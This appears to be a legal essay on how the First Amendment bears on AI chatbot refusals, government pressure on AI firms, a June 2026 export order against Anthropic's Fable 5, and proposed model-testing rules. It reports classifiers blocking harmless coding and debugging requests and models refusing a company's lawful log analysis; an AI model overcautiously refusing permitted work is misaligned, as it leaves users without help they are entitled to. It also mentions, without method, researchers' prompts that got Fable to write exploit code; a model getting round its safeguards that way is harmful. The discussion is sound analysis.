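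Justice Amy Coney Barrett's doubts about AI in that case are less of a problem for refusals than for ordinary answers. She thought an algorithm might express its owners' choices if it applied a rule they had written, but she was unsure about a platform that let an AI tool decide what counted as hateful. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company's staff deliberately set the model's classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers, to block many requests that are probably harmless. They made this "safety margin" much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so the classifiers are applying a policy that people chose.

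Oddly, a company may therefore have a clearer right to withhold an answer than to give one. A court might still doubt that a policy of refusing to help with hacking expresses anything, since it is more like a safety catch on a tool than a newspaper's decision to reject an article. Either way, the customer has no right to the answer, because the right to receive information depends on someone being willing to provide it.

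### Pressure from officials

In the 1950s Rhode Island set up a commission to protect young people from unsuitable reading, but gave it no power to ban anything. The commission sent a book distributor lists of publications it considered objectionable, thanked him in advance for his cooperation and reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer then called to ask what he had done about the lists. The distributor stopped selling the books, and four publishers sued. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that this was censorship, even though the distributor had been legally free to ignore the notices.

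The Supreme Court applied the same principle in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*. The NRA alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had told executives of the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The justices unanimously held that officials may criticize and persuade, but may not use threats of official action to punish or suppress speech. Courts consider the official's tone and authority, whether the listener felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences. A Commerce Department official who tells OpenAI that its model reveals too much about explosives is giving an opinion. If the official adds that the company's export licences depend on changing the model, that is probably a threat.

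Users would have trouble relying on these cases because the Court in *Murthy v. Missouri* also required proof that officials had caused the loss. Social media platforms had their own reasons to remove posts about COVID-19, and some had started before officials asked. AI companies also have their own reasons to refuse requests, such as avoiding lawsuits and bad publicity. If an older version of a model is still available, a user can run the same prompt on it and on newer versions to show when the refusals began, but this wouldn't show why they began.

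The company would usually be the better plaintiff, but it may not want to sue a government that buys its products and controls its exports. Anthropic did sue over the supply chain label, but in that dispute the government wanted Claude to refuse less. The Pentagon had demanded "all lawful uses" of the model, and Anthropic would not drop its contractual limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

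In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) cites *Vullo* for the point that officials can violate the First Amendment by attacking a speaker's business relationships. But Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a divided D.C. Circuit panel sided with the government in a related case over Claude's exclusion under a different statute. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) attributes that outcome to the contract terms Anthropic had refused, not to its speech. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic has asked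 the court to reconsider, warning that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

These rulings more clearly protect a company that criticizes the government than one that quietly declines to do what the government wants. They are also an imperfect guide to chatbot refusals, because the disputed limits were only written rules, and Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

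### Refusals required by law

A statute that required models to refuse certain requests would be state action. If a court treated the outputs as speech, users could challenge the statute as listeners, and the result would depend on which requests the models had to refuse.

Suppose Congress required every model to refuse to give detailed instructions for making nerve agents. The best-known limit on laws against dangerous speech comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court reversed a Ku Klux Klan leader's conviction for a speech at a rally. The Court held that the government may punish people for advocating lawbreaking only if they intend to produce imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. A recipe for sarin doesn't urge anyone to act, and following it could take months, so it would not count as incitement.

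But *Brandenburg* is about advocacy, and courts treat practical help with a crime differently. In 1993 a hired killer murdered three people in Maryland after studying *Hit Man*, a book of instructions for contract killing. The victims' families sued the publisher. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit let the case proceed, partly because the publisher had conceded for the sake of argument that it meant to assist murderers. Since 1999 federal law has also made it a crime to teach someone to make a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends the information to be used for a violent federal crime, or knows that the student intends to use it for one.

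Both *Rice* and the 1999 law depend on what the speaker intended or knew, and Anthropic's staff know nothing about most of Claude's conversations. However, a chatbot's user may explain what the instructions are for, which a reader of *Hit Man* could not do. A law requiring a chatbot to refuse to help after a user has described a plan to kill someone would stay close to existing law, and courts would probably uphold it.

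A law requiring models to refuse weapons questions from everyone, including toxicologists, would be content-based and face strict scrutiny. It might still survive if it covered only details that would materially help someone kill large numbers of people. The government's interest in preventing such killing is as strong as any, and no less restrictive rule would reliably identify a dangerous user among millions. A ban on all "weapons information" would fail because it would cover encyclopedia entries on how nerve agents affect the body.

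A law requiring models to refuse "misleading" political answers would be much harder to defend. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military honours, and six justices rejected the idea that false statements are unprotected simply because they are false. Four years later, in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*, the Sixth Circuit struck down an Ohio law against false statements in election campaigns. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris challenged a California law against deceptive election content, and a federal judge there applied similar reasoning to AI and blocked most of the law.

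The word "misleading" would add to the problem, because a true statement can mislead by what it leaves out. An official would have to decide how much an answer about tariffs must say about prices. Just Security points out that China already requires developers to show that a model meets its content controls before they offer it to the public. This law would give American officials a similar job. Congress could safely forbid narrower categories of speech, such as false information about when and where to vote. The Court suggested in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018) that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting procedures.

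These arguments apply regardless of where the model comes from, so if Congress can require Claude to withhold a nerve-agent recipe, it can require the same of DeepSeek's app.

### The June 2026 export controls

The government has used its export powers to take an American model away from American users, though it did not forbid them to use it. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos had fewer safeguards and only a small group of trusted partners could use it. Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that led Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

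On the evening of 12 June, a letter from the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The requirement took effect immediately and covered foreigners living in the US, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

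Accounts of the danger differ. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic was defending its own product, but outsiders can easily check the claim. If the claim is true, the order kept Americans from getting help they could still get from a Chinese model.

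On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos, and four days later he lifted the controls on both models. In his letter he cited several commitments by Anthropic as the reason, including one to detect and address security risks proactively, according to DW. By then Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

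The order had a weak legal basis. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. A bill to give the department power over remote access was still before Congress. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners from all countries.

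The export rules treat the "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the US as an export, but someone who uses Fable sees only its answers, not its weights or code. The government could reply that a rival can distill a model from enough answers. That is a reasonable worry about a Chinese laboratory sending millions of prompts, but it doesn't explain why a Canadian programmer should lose access.

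### What American users could have claimed

Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued, was an unusually good plaintiff. The company was Californian, but some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada, so the order directly prevented them from using the model its product relied on. Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex. It also argued that the model and its outputs were informational materials, according to Harvard Law Review. However, the exemption for informational materials does not apply to the export-control statute on which the order rested.

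A First Amendment claim might have been a better choice, partly because the export-control statute exempts the department's decisions from most administrative-law review. The government would have answered that it had not forbidden any American citizen to use Fable and that Anthropic had decided to shut it off for everyone. This answer is weak because the order left Anthropic no time to do anything else, and because a court could consider what customers lost, as in *Smith v. California*.

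A court would probably have applied intermediate scrutiny, since the order was about hacking rather than opinions. The government could have asked the court to defer to its judgment of the danger. But it would have struggled to explain why it could not give Anthropic a few days to build a nationality check, or let lawyers keep using the model to draft contracts while Anthropic blocked cybersecurity work. EFF argues more broadly that people need such tools to express themselves, and compares the order to the 1990s controls on encryption software. That comparison fits a developer publishing code better than a customer who never sees the code.

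A French graduate student in Boston would have had the most direct claim. The Supreme Court recognized in *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945) that foreigners living in the US have freedom of speech, and the order applied directly to the student as a foreign national. The department's definition of a foreign national excluded permanent residents, so they could lose access only because Anthropic had to shut it off for everyone.

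When Fable's new classifier blocks a programmer's harmless debugging request, the programmer could argue that the refusal is the government's doing, as the distributor's decision was in *Bantam Books*, but would probably lose. The evidence of official involvement is much better than it was in *Murthy*, because Anthropic describes the government's part in the change. But Anthropic says it wanted to fix the problem, and it could keep the classifier even if a court told officials not to interfere. The officials also seem to have been worried about hacking, not about anything Fable might say on a public question.

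If Fable was among the models that blocked Hugging Face's logs, it did so about two weeks after Anthropic introduced the new classifier. Official pressure may therefore have helped push an American company towards a Chinese model. But logs full of live attack code would probably have triggered the old safeguards too, and Opus, which the order did not cover, reportedly also refused.

### Safety tests for every model

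Commerce's order singled out one company, but the testing scheme that Mark MacCarthy proposes in Just Security would cover every developer. Testing would continue after release, so that officials could withdraw a model if a flaw appeared later. He argues that any safety rules good enough for American models should be good enough for Chinese ones. The possible testers he mentions include an industry body like the one that regulates American stockbrokers, a network of auditors under CAISI and a neutral international agency.

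*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) contrasts the voluntary American review, which takes place 30 days before release, with China's compulsory scheme, under which developers had registered more than 700 models by the end of 2025. China's example shows that an industry can grow quickly under compulsory review, but also that a government can easily use such review to control political content.

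That danger is the basis of the prior-restraint objection. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, the film-licensing case, the Supreme Court said that a censor must act within a short fixed time, go to court to stop a film and prove there that the film is unprotected. A testing agency that could delay its decision for a year would fail all these requirements. But the Court later held in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a case about rally permits, that a content-neutral permit scheme doesn't need all of *Freedman*'s safeguards. It does need clear standards and a way to challenge a refusal in court.

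Testing whether a model can break into a computer network looks content-neutral, but testing whether it explains how to culture a dangerous virus does not, because examiners have to read the answers and judge their subject. Congress would be wise to give the whole scheme deadlines and quick access to a court. If Congress also let examiners consider "bias" or "misinformation", the scheme would become a licensing system for political opinions, and the good reasons for the other tests would not justify that part.

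A foreign developer may also refuse to take part. If Alibaba chose not to submit Qwen to an American agency, its American users would lose a model that might have passed. The solution is to let anyone submit published weights, including a university or a company such as AWS. CAISI has already tested Kimi K3, so examiners can study a Chinese model without requiring its developer to apply for permission.

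### Tests that open weights cannot pass

A neutral rule could still exclude almost every useful Chinese model. For example, it might require each developer to prove that users cannot remove the model's safeguards, or that the developer can cut off anyone who misuses it. OpenAI could more or less meet that standard for a model on its own servers, but no developer could meet it for open weights, which are beyond its control once published. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, so in practice the rule would ban them without naming China.

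A court would not consider that enough to make it a disguised nationality rule. In *McCullen v. Coakley*, the Supreme Court said that a neutral law does not become content-based just because it affects some subjects more than others. A challenger would need evidence of purpose, such as an exemption for American open models that failed the same test. MacCarthy suspects that officials who call Chinese open models too risky but accept American ones are using safety as a cover for protectionism.

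The neutral rule would have one weakness compared with a ban on Chinese models, because it would also stop American companies, universities and research institutes from publishing their own weights. They have First Amendment rights, and many have good lawyers to bring a challenge. They could point out that the rule bans a whole way of distributing models, including small ones that are no more dangerous than a search engine. A court applying intermediate scrutiny would probably find that the rule burdened much more activity than necessary.

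A better test would measure how much a model with its safeguards removed adds to what people can already do with widely available tools. Anthropic has proposed a similar criterion for judging the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. A version of Qwen small enough for a home computer would almost certainly pass such a test today. A model with trillions of parameters that could attack power stations by itself might fail, whether it was Chinese or American. The rule would then exclude some open models because of their abilities, so it could fairly be called a safety rule.

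Anthropic supports testing all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, according to Just Security. Because it sells access to closed models, it would gain if the tests removed cheap open competitors from the market. That is a reason to look carefully at how the tests define a pass, but it doesn't make testing a bad idea.

### Whether refusals help the user or the government

Users can argue that a ban on foreign models is harder to justify when American models refuse their requests. When a court asks whether people have another way to get what a law takes away, a model that blocks the request does not provide one. The June order strengthens this argument because it showed that an American model can become unavailable overnight. The next day, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face later used. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Z.ai promoted it as something any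 business could download and run regardless of borders.

The government can argue the opposite from the same facts. American companies block exploit code because some people who request it are criminals. If they can download a Chinese model that will write it, the American safeguards mostly inconvenience honest customers. On this view, the more carefully American companies restrict their own models, the more sense it makes to block the foreign one. Hugging Face's account gives this argument some support, since the company complained that usage policies bound its own staff but not its attacker.

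The better argument depends on whether the government could forbid the answer itself. If Congress may require Claude to refuse a nerve-agent recipe, nobody has a stronger right to get the same recipe from Qwen. But Hugging Face was doing something lawful and useful, and the providers' crude filters blocked it. Anthropic is free to be that cautious with its own product. If the government then banned the models that would do the work, it would impose a private company's filter settings on the whole country. The user's case would be stronger still if officials had pressed for those settings, because the government would have helped cause the refusals and then banned the alternative.

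This argument supports access to capable open models in general, not only Chinese ones. The government could also reduce the problem by encouraging companies to give trusted users fuller access. The Northern District of California recounts that when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Mythos 5 was available to selected defenders on the same principle.

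Trusted access works less well for a small company that discovers an intrusion outside business hours and hasn't already been approved. If the government helps decide who is trusted, a company also has to make itself known to officials before it can ask the model a question, which is close to what the Post Office required of Corliss Lamont. In June federal officials approved which American organisations could use Mythos 5, and Mayer Brown reports that another developer, at the government's request, limited a new model to partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government.
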